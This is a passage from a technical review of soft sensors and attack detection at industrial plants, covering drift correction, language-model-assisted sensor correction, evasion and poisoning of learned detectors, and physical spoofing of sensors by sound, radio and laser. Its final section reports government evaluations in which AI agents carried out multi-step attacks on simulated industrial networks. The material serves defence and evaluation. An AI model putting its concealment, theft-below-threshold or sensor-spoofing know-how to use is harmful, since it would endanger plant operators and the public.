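The watermark signal may have to be larger than the theory suggests. Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested watermarking on a scaled-down water network with six consumer tanks. They overrode the normal controllers and varied each valve at random between 25 and 45 percent open, because smaller movements did not show up in the flow readings. With 250 readings per test, the detector caught every replay at five of the tanks but only 71 percent at the sixth. With ten readings, the detection rate ranged from 53 to 88 percent.

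The tanks still received the right amount of water on average, which is enough for a tank. A column whose product purity must stay steady from hour to hour could hardly tolerate such swings in its steam. Ahmed and colleagues also mention extra wear and energy use, and the method does not suit equipment that can only be on or off. An attacker who can see the control signal as it changes and has a good model of the plant may be able to imitate the response.

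The correlation test also misses a constant offset. If someone adds two degrees to the live temperature reading, the reading still contains the response to the secret signal, so $C$ does not change. A plant therefore needs the residual check as well.

### Judging a detector by the damage it allows

Developers usually report the share of test attacks their detector catches, but an attacker who knows the detector will choose an attack that was not tested. In 2016, Urbina and colleagues proposed judging a detector instead by how much damage an attacker can do without setting it off.

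In the three-meter balance, suppose a thief takes bottom product from the pipe after the meter and lowers the meter's reading to match, so that the plant's records agree with what it delivers. A thief who can also see the other two meters can keep the imbalance just below the alarm limit of 2.6 tonnes an hour. The plant can then lose up to 62 tonnes a day without triggering the alarm.

Suppose the software also averages the imbalance over 16 hourly checks. If the meters' errors are independent from hour to hour, averaging divides their standard deviation by four, and the engineers can set a second limit at 0.65 tonnes an hour. Averaging does not remove a fixed calibration error, so the meters would have to be accurate enough to justify this lower limit. With it, the thief can take at most about 16 tonnes a day unnoticed. If every test attack changed a meter by 10 tonnes an hour, both designs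 would detect them all, and the test would not show the difference between the designs.

Engineers can also set each sensor's alarm limits according to the damage an undetected attack could do. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume an attacker who knows the whole system and can falsify a fixed number of sensors. For any choice of limits, they estimate how far this attacker could move a critical reading without triggering an alarm. Their algorithm then tightens the limits on sensors where an attack does the most harm and loosens them where it does the least, so that the total number of false alarms hardly rises. In their experiments, this significantly reduced the effect of an undetected attack.

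On the column, the engineers would tighten the limits on the temperatures and pressures that feed the soft sensor and accept larger errors in other readings, such as the cooling water temperature. Ghafouri and colleagues measure harm by the gap between the false reading and the true one. A plant would still have to estimate the physical damage that gap would cause, since a one-degree error may spoil the bottom product but make no difference in a storage tank.

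### When the plant model is learned

Few relations in a plant are as simple as the mass balance. It is much harder to write down how the bottom temperature depends on pressure, reboiler heat and feed composition, but a machine-learning model can estimate this from past data. Ghafouri and colleagues train one such model for each sensor to predict its reading from all the others. This adds relations that a false set of readings has to satisfy, including some that neither the engineers nor the attacker know about. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) reports that replaying fewer than 95 percent of a system's signals increased the number of alarms, because the recording no longer matched the rest.

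The model's errors make theft harder to detect. Suppose the column has no meter on its top product, and a learned model estimates that flow with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes an hour, compared with 0.5 for a meter. The standard deviation of the imbalance rises from 0.87 to 2.1, and the alarm limit must rise from 2.6 to 6.4 to avoid more false alarms. Without averaging, the thief could now take about 150 tonnes a day without triggering the alarm. If the model drifts, its residuals grow, and the engineers must either accept more false alarms or raise the limit again.

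A mass balance also holds in conditions the plant has never operated in, as long as the engineers account for liquid building up inside the column. A learned relation is reliable only near its training data. During a start-up it may produce large residuals even when every instrument is correct, and operators who often see these false alarms will learn to ignore the alarm. Retraining carries a different risk, because the model will learn to treat any falsified readings in the new data as normal.

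A second model with the same inputs as the soft sensor adds little, since falsified pressure, temperature and feed readings would mislead both. The laboratory sample does not depend on those instruments, so taking it more often or at unannounced times would probably help the plant more than adding the second model.

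## Experiments on accuracy, drift and stated uncertainty

A plant that cannot take laboratory samples more often has to make better use of the few it has. Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a soft sensor accurate between samples, and they test these methods on a few simulated and recorded datasets.

### The test data

The best-known simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which imitates a chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. It produces 41 measurements, and researchers can switch on any of 20 disturbances, such as a change in feed composition or a sticking valve. They use it mainly to test fault detection, because they know exactly when each fault began. IndPenSim simulates a 100,000-litre penicillin fermentation, and three of the recent experiments described below use it.

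Soft-sensor researchers often use two refinery records. The debutanizer record comes from a distillation column, where a model estimates the butane left in the bottom product from seven measurements of temperature, pressure and flow. This task is close to the purity estimate in the running example. The sulphur-recovery record has about 10,000 readings of gas and air flows, from which a model estimates the hydrogen sulphide and sulphur dioxide leaving the unit. Neither record marks when an instrument failed, so researchers have to add faults themselves to test how a model handles them.

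Other experiments use a company's own data. These are closer to what a plant would face today, but outsiders cannot repeat the test.

### What a good score means

Most papers report the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ are the measured values in the test data, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's estimates and $\bar{y}$ the average measured value. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0. The score also depends on how much the product varied during the test. If the butane content hardly changed, even small errors produce a low $R^2$.

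The way researchers split the data can affect the measured error more than the choice of model does. If they randomly assign 80 percent of the records to training, 96 percent of the test records will have at least one adjacent record in the training set. Butane content changes little from one record to the next, so a flexible model can score well by reproducing the value of an adjacent record. In operation, later records are not available to the model. At Slovnaft, where the samples were days apart, a random split lowered the apparent error by only an eighth. The effect is probably larger when records are closer together in time.

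In *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, Chen, Li and Zio (2026) build and tune their models on the first 1,596 samples of the debutanizer record and test them on the last 598. The models receive no past butane values. Their best average $R^2$ is 0.74, so the typical error is about half the standard deviation of the butane content. *Slack More, Predict Better* reports an $R^2$ of 0.998 on the same benchmark. The two figures are comparable only if the inputs and the split match, because prediction is much easier with recent butane values.

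Even when the data are split by time, tuning results can favor a model that is less accurate on later data. Chen and colleagues also tried adding up to five readings of each input that their method had rejected as too recent to affect the butane. The error on the tuning data fell with each addition, but the error on the later test data was lowest with three additions and then rose.

### Choosing inputs by cause

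The debutanizer model has 700 possible inputs, made up of 100 past readings from each of seven instruments. Many of them correlate with the butane content only by coincidence, and a model that relies on them may fail later. Chen and colleagues therefore try to keep only the inputs that affect the butane content.

Their method uses the fact that an effect carries information about its cause. If the reflux flow (liquid returning to the top of the column) affects the butane, the butane record should contain information about earlier reflux. For each moment, the software takes four successive butane values and finds the five other moments with the most similar pattern. It averages the reflux from a fixed time before those five moments and compares this average with the actual reflux. A close match suggests that reflux affects butane after that delay. The software repeats this for every instrument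 and every delay up to 100 records. It then tries different cut-offs for the strength of the match, trains a linear model on the inputs above each cut-off, and keeps the cut-off that gives the lowest error on the tuning data.

Choosing inputs by causal analysis cut their number from 700 to 105 in a typical run and raised the average $R^2$ from 0.60 to 0.74. Choosing them by simple correlation gave 0.70, so the causal analysis accounts for less than a third of the gain. A stricter version of the analysis, which removes influences that pass through other instruments, averaged 0.72 but was more stable. When the researchers moved the boundary between training and tuning data, the stricter version's worst score was 0.715, compared with 0.678 for the first version. Neural networks did much worse on the same data, probably because they overfitted. A recurrent network scored 0.42 and a Transformer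 scored 0.30.

The method therefore mainly addresses the scarcity of laboratory samples. Even so, Chen and colleagues had about 1,500 butane values for training and tuning, eight times as many as Slovnaft's 181.

Some causes also do not show up in data from normal operation. Pressure should affect the butane content, but the controller held it so steady that the analysis showed no effect, and the model version with the best average score left it out in that run. Such a model would not respond if the pressure later began to vary. On the running column, engineers should keep pressure as an input on physical grounds, even if the data show no effect.

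### Intervals without spare samples

Conformal prediction guarantees how often, on average, its intervals contain the true value, but it needs laboratory values held out from training. In *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler*, Ma, Le Ny and colleagues (2026) try to obtain reliable intervals without holding out any of these values.

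An ordinary soft sensor uses the one set of coefficients that fits the training data best. When samples are few, many other sets fit almost as well and give different estimates. Ma and colleagues use this disagreement to measure uncertainty:

1. They define two small models, one for the estimate and one for the amount of noise to expect at the current inputs.
2. They draw a number of coefficient sets at random, for example 64, so that sets which agree better with the data are more likely. A diffusion sampler makes the draws. Each set starts at zero and changes in small random steps, while a trained network steers it towards values that fit.
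3. Each set produces its own estimate with its own noise, and the software combines them into one distribution. The middle 95 percent of that distribution is the 95 percent interval.

They tested this at an ammonia plant, where too much carbon monoxide poisons the catalyst and the laboratory measures it offline. They trained the model, which used 26 instrument readings as inputs, on the first 80 percent of the record and tested it on the rest. With 64 sets, the share of true values inside the intervals differed from the stated share by 0.8 percentage points on average and 2.3 at worst, so a 95 percent interval contained the true value at least 92.7 percent of the time. The average gap was 3.2 points with the single best-fitting set and 10.6 with dropout, a common shortcut that randomly switches off parts of a network. The estimates themselves were only slightly more accurate with 64 sets,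 with an $R^2$ of 0.957 compared with 0.943 for the single set.

In the penicillin simulation, the average gap was 4.3 points and the largest was 7.2. The training batches ran under manual or open-loop operation and the test batches under automatic control, which may explain part of the difference, but the inputs and the model were different too. The researchers also scored the intervals partly against estimates, because they drew a smooth curve through the laboratory measurements to get a reference value for every reading.

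The method helps when laboratory samples are scarce, because every laboratory value can be used for training. Ma and colleagues did not test it with drift or faulty sensors, where there is reason to expect problems. If the column's bottom thermometer reads two degrees low, all 64 sets receive the same false temperature. They may then agree closely on a wrong purity, which would give the operator a narrow interval around the wrong value.

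### A changed operating mode

When a plant changes products or the seasons change, its operating conditions may move outside the range of the model's training data. Retraining on the new data can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned about earlier conditions. *Learning, fast and slow* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and Scattolini, 2025) avoids this by keeping a separate neural network for each operating mode.

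The software weights each network's estimate by how close the current inputs are to that network's training data. It measures closeness by the Mahalanobis distance,

$$T^2 = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

where $z$ holds the current inputs, $\mu$ their averages in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Suppose the column's pressure and bottom temperature have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, $T^2$ is 2.4. If the pressure is 1.5 above and the temperature 1.5 below, $T^2$ is 45, although neither value is unusual by itself.

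A control chart uses the same distance to detect a new mode. The engineers set its limit so that 99.73 percent of normal points stay below it. For two normally distributed inputs, that limit is a $T^2$ of about 11.8. When enough points exceed it, the engineers train another network on the new data and add it to the others. The method also has a faster part, a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that predicts the networks' current error from their recent errors and adds the prediction to the estimate.

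In a simulated energy system, the combination was more accurate than conventional adaptation methods. But the fast part updates at every time step and needs the true output each time. The column would provide only one new purity value every four days, so the fast part would do little more there than bias correction already does. The slow part suits the column better, though collecting even 30 laboratory values in a new mode would take four months.

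A change in feedstock is harder to handle if it does not show in the measured inputs, because the weights would stay the same while the estimates became wrong.

### Correcting a faulty input

A drifting thermometer can cause errors in any of these models. The usual remedy is to estimate each reading from the others, as residual checks do, but some readings are not independent. For example, the software may calculate the column's reboiler heat from the steam flow. The two values then agree perfectly even when the steam meter is wrong, so neither can be used to check the other.

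Zong, Jia and He (2026), in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, use a language model to find such connections in the plant's documents. Their method, MCC, works as follows:

1. Before training, the language model describes each measurement from the variable list and process documents, including where it comes from, what it depends on and which others could check it independently.
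2. A second model turns each description into a list of 128 numbers, which then stays fixed.
3. A small numerical model learns from normal data to estimate each reading from up to six suitable readings, current or recent, of other variables. The descriptions determine which are suitable.
4. In operation, the software compares each reading with this reference. It subtracts the typical disagreement among the other instruments, so that a real change in the whole process does not look like a fault in one sensor.
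5. If a large disagreement remains, the software moves the reading towards the reference before the soft sensor uses it.

The corrected reading is

$$x^{c} = (1 - \eta a)\,x + \eta a\,x^{*}$$

where $x$ is the original reading, $x^{*}$ the reference, and $\eta$ a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for a more reliable reference. The strength $a$ is zero unless the disagreement exceeds 95 percent of those in normal data, and rises to 1 when it exceeds all of them. Suppose the column's thermometer reads 100 degrees, the reference is 102, $\eta$ is 0.8, and the disagreement exceeds 98 percent of normal ones. Then $a$ is 0.6, and the soft sensor receives 100.96 degrees. The correction removes about half the error.

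The researchers tested MCC with eight kinds of neural network on three tasks: the temperature of a steel ladle, the concentration of sludge from a mineral thickener, and the penicillin simulation. MCC reduced the average error by 80.3 percent when they added offsets, drift, spikes and other faults to the inputs, and by 30.7 percent when they added none. They also looked more closely at 47 faults in the penicillin task. MCC helped with 46 of them and failed on one, an offset in a temperature reading.

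MCC helps with faulty input sensors, but much less with changes in the process itself. On the thickener's original test data, where most scenarios involve changes in load, material or equipment, $R^2$ stayed near 0.2 with or without it. Its protection against false corrections can also leave real faults uncorrected. When the researchers shifted 22 penicillin readings together, MCC did not correct the vessel's volume reading. That is the right response to a real process change, but a failing power supply or a shared calibration error could produce the same pattern.

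### Correcting the estimate from shift logs

Operators often know about a change before it appears in the model's inputs. A shift log may record a new feedstock, or a maintenance report may record a replaced transmitter, but an ordinary soft sensor cannot use either record. Zong and colleagues propose ROAM, a method that converts such records into a correction without changing the soft sensor.

At the start of each operating period, for example after a maintenance job, a language model reads the logs and some statistics from the first readings. For each of the five kinds of error that the researchers distinguish, from a fixed offset to a hidden change in load, it gives a direction, a strength and a confidence. It also gives an overall uncertainty. ROAM uses direction times strength as its first guess at the size of the error, with a variance of

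$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\min}^2 + (\sigma_{\max}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2)\,\frac{(1 - c) + u}{2}$$

where $c$ is the confidence and $u$ the overall uncertainty. Suppose the column's log mentions a lighter feed, and the language model reports a load change with strength 0.6, confidence 0.8 and uncertainty 0.2. The first guess is 0.6, with a variance one fifth of the way from the minimum to the maximum. A vague log entry might give a confidence of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.7. The variance would then be seven tenths of the way up, and later evidence would quickly outweigh the guess.

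Numerical software then updates the guess when laboratory values arrive and when the instrument readings depart from their usual pattern, and adds the resulting correction to the soft sensor's estimate. It reduces the correction, almost to zero if necessary, when the evidence is weak or the conditions are unlike those in training.

Zong and colleagues trained soft sensors on six normal scenarios from a thickener in Nanjing and tested them on changes that were not in the training data. When the change was hidden, such as different slurry or failed chemical dosing, ROAM reduced the average error of a recurrent network by 20 percent, from 0.0230 to 0.0183. The reduced error was still about 800 times the error in normal running. When sensors were faulty, ROAM reduced the error by 25 percent. In the penicillin simulation, it reduced the error under process faults by 7 to 25 percent, depending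 on the soft sensor, and closed only part of the gap in a severe aeration fault.

ROAM thus addresses changed feedstock and, to a lesser extent, faulty sensors, but the logs contribute little to its results. Under hidden changes, the delayed laboratory values produced 54 percent of the improvement and the instrument readings produced 43 percent. The remaining 3 percent came from replacing a neutral first guess with the language model's guess, which is based on the logs. For faulty sensors, this replacement produced about a fifth of the improvement. The logs should help most before the first laboratory value arrives, so a test with samples four days apart would better measure their value.

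### Whether language models add a new source of error

A language model can misread a log or invent a connection between two instruments, and the error could reach the steam valve. Both methods limit this risk by keeping the model away from live readings. MCC uses the model only before training, and ROAM uses it once per operating period. Ordinary numerical software calculates the correction in both methods.

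For MCC, the researchers tested the effect of wrong descriptions by assigning them to the wrong instruments. With one network in the penicillin test with added faults, the average error was 3.28 without MCC, 2.64 with the shuffled descriptions and 0.93 with the correct ones. Choosing references by correlation alone gave 1.82, so using the language model reduced the error considerably in this test. Even the shuffled descriptions gave a lower average error than no correction, though they could still make the results worse at a particular instrument. Zong and colleagues name incomplete or outdated documents as the method's main limit, and recommend checking the descriptions against field records. An engineer could do that in an afternoon for a column with eleven candidate inputs.

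ROAM is harder to check in advance because its language model makes a new judgement whenever conditions change, often when operators are busiest. The software logs each judgement and correction, which helps later investigations. Replacing the language model with one of three others changed the average error by no more than 5 percent, so the choice of model hardly matters. However, the experiments did not test the effect of a false log entry. If a technician records work on the wrong transmitter, all four models may draw the same wrong conclusion.

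Removing the main limit on ROAM's corrections reduced errors further under hidden changes. But when the change was already visible in the inputs, removing the limit raised the average error from 0.00055 to 0.00073, above the uncorrected soft sensor's 0.00067. Even with all limits in place, ROAM slightly increased the error of a Transformer when sensors were faulty. Zong and colleagues therefore do not guarantee an improvement in every case.

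They also argue that leaving the soft sensor unchanged preserves its certification. This is only partly convincing. The controller acts on the corrected estimate, so engineers would also have to validate the correction, including the largest error it could add.

### When to retrain, and on what

A plant can retrain its model on fixed dates, retrain it in response to a trigger, or leave it unchanged and correct its output. A faulty instrument, a laboratory mistake or deliberate tampering with the records can feed bad data into any of these approaches.

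| Approach | How bad data get in | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic retraining | Every fault since the last retraining enters the training set | Older data dilute a short fault |
| Triggered retraining | A faulty sensor can itself trigger the retraining | Engineers can check the instruments first and keep the old model |
| Correction without retraining | One wrong laboratory value shifts the estimate at once | A cap on the correction, and later correct values |

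If the column's engineers retrain the model each month on the latest 181 laboratory values, only seven or eight of those values are new. If a thermometer began to drift two weeks ago, the fault affects three or four samples, so the coefficients hardly change. For the same reason, the model barely adapts to a new feedstock. Using only the latest 30 values lets it adapt faster, but the three or four affected samples then make up a tenth or more of the training set.

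Triggered retraining avoids needless changes, but the trigger does not identify the cause. Either a drifting thermometer or a new operating mode can push $T^2$ over its limit. If the thermometer is the cause and the engineers retrain without checking, the model learns to compensate for the drift, and its estimates become wrong again when a technician repairs the thermometer. The separate networks of Boca de Giuli and colleagues make this mistake easier to undo, because the engineers can delete the new network and keep the old ones.

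A correction responds fastest, so it is the most exposed to a single bad value. ROAM's update from laboratory values shows how to moderate this. For a fixed offset alone, it moves the correction by a fraction

$$K = \frac{P}{P + \sigma_y^2}$$

of the difference between the laboratory value and the corrected estimate. Here $P$ is the variance of the current guess and $\sigma_y^2$ that of the laboratory's errors. Suppose the soft sensor is accurate, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.05 percentage points, and one laboratory value is 0.1 too high. $K$ is 0.8, so the estimate moves 0.08 in the wrong direction. After the next two correct values, eight days later, it is still off by 0.03. ROAM discards the correction at the start of each new operating period, so the mistake does not last indefinitely.

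Retraining may also fail to help when the data are good. In the thickener test with hidden changes, retraining the whole network left the error at 0.0229, almost the same as the unchanged model's 0.0230. ROAM reduced it to 0.0185 even without information from the logs. Retraining the whole network did better than ROAM only when the change was visible in the inputs.

For the column, this favours small, capped corrections after each laboratory value, and retraining only after technicians have checked the instruments and the laboratory has repeated any suspicious sample. Before the retrained model takes over, the engineers should test it on held-out old samples from each operating mode. Errors in the recent data cannot affect those samples, so the test would show whether the model has become worse in conditions the plant may return to.

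## Experiments with deliberate attacks

The faults in those experiments were real or simulated accidents. An attacker chooses which readings to falsify and by how much, so a model that can handle a drifting thermometer may still fail against someone who knows how the model works. Researchers have used false data to make machine learning models produce wrong outputs, disturbed instruments with sound and radio waves, and had AI agents try to break into copies of industrial networks.

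### The SWaT testbed

Much of the research on learned attack detectors uses data from one small plant, the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about five gallons of treated water a minute. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, describe the plant's six stages, which run from the raw water tank through ultrafiltration, chlorine removal and reverse osmosis to distribution. The plant records data from 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, once a second.

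Researchers created the best-known dataset by running the plant continuously for eleven days. They ran it without attacks for the first week, then carried out 36. Some were meant to overflow or empty a tank, others to break a pipe or stop the filters. The record of the attack period has one entry per second. Of its 449,919 entries, 53,900 (12 percent) fall within an attack, so the average attack lasted about 25 minutes.

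The dataset was recorded from real pumps and water, and every second is labelled, unlike in the refinery records. But it covers only one small plant over a few days, so a detector that learns that plant's operating patterns may not work at other plants.

Researchers train two main types of detector on such data. A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attack. A reconstruction detector learns only from normal operation. It compresses each set of readings, rebuilds it, and raises an alarm when the rebuilt set differs too much from the original. In either case, precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of attack entries that raise an alarm. The F1 score combines them:

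$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Mustafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best recurrent network scored 0.80 on SWaT. If precision and recall were both 0.80, the network would miss three hours of the recorded attacks and raise false alarms for another three.

### Readings altered to hide an attack

In 2020, Erba and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has already disturbed a plant can hide the disturbance from a reconstruction detector. One of their datasets came from WADI, a water distribution testbed with 82 sensor signals. When the attacker altered four of these signals, the detector's recall (the share of entries recorded during an attack that it flagged) fell from 68% to 12%.

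Attackers can evade a detector with false sensor readings even when its model is kept secret. Erba and colleagues compared an attacker who knows the detector and its alarm limits with one who knows only that the plant uses deep learning. The second attacker learns from intercepted data what normal readings look like, without testing false readings on the detector, which could raise an alarm. This method worked against three types of neural network, so replacing one type with another is not a reliable defence. The team also carried out the attacks on a real testbed, where the software calculated each false reading within milliseconds.

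One weakness of such detectors is that they average the error over all sensors:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a reading and $\hat{x}_i$ its rebuilt value. Suppose that 78 sensors have a squared error of 0.01 each, that four disturbed ones have an error of 1, and that the alarm sounds when the average exceeds 0.05. The average is 0.058, so the alarm sounds. If the attacker reduces the four errors to 0.8, the average falls to 0.049 and the alarm does not sound, although those four errors are still 80 times as large as the others. A separate limit for each sensor would catch them but would also cause more false alarms.

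The attacks also depend on which part of the system the attacker can access. Erba and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts readings on their way from the controllers to the supervisory system, and a detector that monitors passively. Concealment works less well when the attacker controls fewer signals. Authenticating every signal would eventually prevent concealment on the plant's network, but it would impair normal operation. An intruder in the historian or the detector's computer could still alter the data there.

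Engineers could partly defend the distillation column at lower cost by sending the detector the reading from the trip's own pressure transmitter over a separate one-way connection. If an intruder in the supervisory system then falsified the pressure that the soft sensor uses, the two pressure readings would no longer agree. The temperatures and flows would still need authentication or a second instrument.

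Another common defence is to train the detector on examples altered to make it misclassify. Mustafa and colleagues altered entries from the SWaT attack record with a method that changes the few readings that most influence a classifier's output. The method requires complete knowledge of the model. In an earlier test that they cite, changing about 4 percent of the inputs made a network misclassify 97 percent of the time. They report that the altered SWaT entries significantly lowered the detection rate.

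They then combined 112,480 altered entries with 410,400 normal ones and trained three new classifiers, all based on decision trees. The retrained approach was 95 percent accurate on the original attack record.

### Why detection scores can be too high

That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Because 88 percent of the entries in the attack record are normal, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88 percent accurate.

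At 95 percent accuracy, the detector misclassifies about 22,500 entries, but the accuracy alone does not show how many of these errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. If all were missed attacks, the detector would have missed 42 percent of the attack entries. If all were false alarms, it would have missed none but would raise false alarms for 80 minutes of a normal day.

The training data also overlap with the test data, because Mustafa and colleagues made the altered entries from the attack record, though they did not train on the record itself. The record has exactly four times as many entries as the altered set, so about one test entry in four probably has an altered copy in the training data. The result suggests that such training helps against variations of known attacks. To show that it helps against new attacks, researchers would have to make the altered entries from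 some of the 36 attacks and test on the others.

A third flaw, called point adjustment, affects many published F1 scores. If a detector raises an alarm at any moment during an attack, the evaluation counts every moment of that attack as detected, on the reasoning that an operator needs only one alarm to respond. The table shows the effect on a twelve-minute series.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
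|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | | | | | X | X | X | X | X | X | | |
| Alarm | | X | | | | | | | | X | | |
| Alarm after adjustment | | X | | | X | X | X | X | X | X | | |

The detector raises one false alarm, in minute 2, and one correct alarm, in the last minute of the attack. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/6, and its F1 is 0.25. Adjustment increases the number of correct alarms to six and leaves the one false alarm, so precision rises to 6/7, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.92. The operator still receives no correct alarm until the last minute of the attack.

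Long attacks make the distortion worse. Suppose a detector ignores the SWaT readings and raises an alarm at random, on average once every 200 seconds. It would almost certainly sound at least once during a 25-minute attack, so its recall after adjustment is practically 1. It would also raise about 1,980 false alarms, which gives a precision of 53,900/55,880, or 0.96, and an F1 of 0.98. The adjusted score would actually be a little lower because the real attacks differ in length. Without adjustment, the detector's F1 is 0.01. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) confirmed the problem in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, with experiments in which random scores could match the best published detectors.

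A plant choosing a detector should therefore ask the supplier how many separate attacks the detector caught, how long it took to raise the first alarm for each one, and how many false alarms it raised per day. The random detector would be ruled out because it would raise more than 400 false alarms a day.

### Poisoned training data and maintenance models

Mustafa and colleagues describe an experiment on SWaT in which researchers stealthily corrupted the training data of a residual-based detector so that it would later miss attacks. The researchers used seven of the recorded attacks.

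Such poisoning can build up over several months. The column's three flow meters have an alarm limit of 2.6 tonnes an hour. Suppose the software resets its zero point every month to the previous month's average imbalance, to correct for slow calibration errors. A thief who stays just below the limit shifts the zero point by nearly 2.6 tonnes an hour after the first month, and can then take twice as much in the second. By the fourth month, the plant is losing about 250 tonnes a day without an alarm, compared with 62 in the first.

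The defence is to limit the total correction as well as each monthly step. If the meters should never drift by more than half a tonne an hour between calibrations, the software should not move their zero by more than that in total until a technician has checked them.

Laboratory values need similar protection. If someone raises 36 of the soft sensor's 181 training values by 0.25 percentage points, a linear model trained on the full set will read about 0.05 points too high on average. Testing the new model on old samples that the attacker could not alter would reveal this. With 40 such samples and a typical error of 0.1 points, the offset would be about three times its standard error. The laboratory should therefore keep its own copy of its results outside the historian.

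There is less evidence about maintenance models. Mustafa and colleagues mention a study that altered the inputs of a condition-based maintenance system, which schedules repairs based on the measured state of the equipment, to evaluate how it performed under attack. Hiding valve damage from such a model does no harm until the valve fails, so the attacker may have to keep the damage hidden for weeks. A technician who opens the valve or tests it by hand will find the damage. This is one more reason not to use a model's diagnosis to justify testing the column's trip less often.

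### Sound, radio waves and light

These attacks all falsify data after the instrument has produced it. Other experiments disturb the sensing element itself, and digital signatures do not protect against that kind of attack.

Low-cost vibration sensors often contain a microscopic accelerometer, in which a mass moves on springs. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) exposed 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers to sound from a nearby loudspeaker. The sound distorted the output of 75 percent of the models, and the researchers could control the output of 65 percent. A smart sensor that listens for valve damage could contain such an accelerometer.

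The deception works partly because the sensor samples its signal at regular intervals. If it samples a rapid vibration at the same point in its cycle each time, the vibration looks like a constant acceleration. Trippel and colleagues propose sampling at slightly random times, which turns the false constant reading into noise that software can average out. A housing that blocks airborne sound should also help without blocking the valve's own vibration, which reaches the sensor through its mounting.

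Pressure sensors can also be sensitive to sound. In *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, Barua, Achamyeleh and Al Faruque (2022) tested eight sensors of a kind used to help keep air from leaking out of infectious-disease laboratories. Six responded strongly to certain audible tones. Sound from about 7 centimetres away could change the reading by 2.5 kilopascals (0.025 bar). With a metre of sampling tube attached, the source had to be within about 2.5 centimetres to have the same effect. A 2.5-kilopascal error could reverse the apparent airflow in a laboratory, but it would hardly matter to a column that trips at several bar.

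Radio waves reach further because they induce voltages in wires and circuits. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) used radio waves from 1 to 2 metres away to inject false sound into consumer devices with microphones. With less than 10 watts, they also disturbed the sensing of implantable heart devices at similar distances in open air. When they placed the devices in salt water to imitate the body, the range fell to about 5 centimetres. They recommend shielding as the simplest defence.

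Industrial instruments start from a better position, since many have to pass an immunity test in a field of 10 volts per metre. A source that radiates $P$ watts equally in all directions produces a field of about

$$E = \frac{\sqrt{30P}}{r}$$

volts per metre at a distance of $r$ metres. For 10 watts, the field falls to the test level at 1.7 metres. A fence or a locked cabinet that keeps people further away than that offers real protection against a small transmitter, but a stronger or directional one reaches further. The standard test also does not search for the signal that would deceive a particular instrument most effectively.

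In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rampazzi and colleagues (2019) used radio waves to shift the temperature readings of an infant incubator without setting off its temperature alarms. The amplifier in the sensor circuit converted the rapid radio signal into a steady offset. A filter after the amplifier cannot remove this offset because it looks the same as a real change in temperature, so the radio signal has to be filtered out before it reaches the amplifier. Tu and colleagues found the usual defences insufficient and built a prototype circuit to detect the interference.

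Attacks with light had the longest range in these experiments. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues, 2020) showed that microphones in voice assistants register a modulated laser as sound from up to 110 metres away. A plant that uses microphones to detect leaks can prevent this attack by fitting them with opaque covers that let sound through.

Measuring the same quantity by a second physical principle protects against unforeseen interference. The column's trip could combine its electronic transmitter with a mechanical pressure switch, whose spring and diaphragm move a contact directly. Radio waves that shift the transmitter's reading would not move the spring. The switch is less precise and technicians have to test it separately, but it would also reduce common-cause failures unrelated to attacks.

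### AI agents as attackers in laboratories

An attacker usually has to be near an instrument to interfere with it physically, but can attack it over the network from anywhere. Network attacks used to require people with rare skills. Several laboratories have now tested whether an AI agent, a model that plans and uses software tools by itself, can replace those people.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the range's office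 IT sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported soon afterwards that a newer version of the same model was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The newer version also completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI expects to take a human 20 hours, in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version.

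These ranges were easier targets than a well-run plant. The agent started with network access and faced no defenders, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off security alerts. At a success rate of 30 percent, an attacker who can try five times without consequences has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. In a real plant, a noisy first failure might alert the staff and end the attack.

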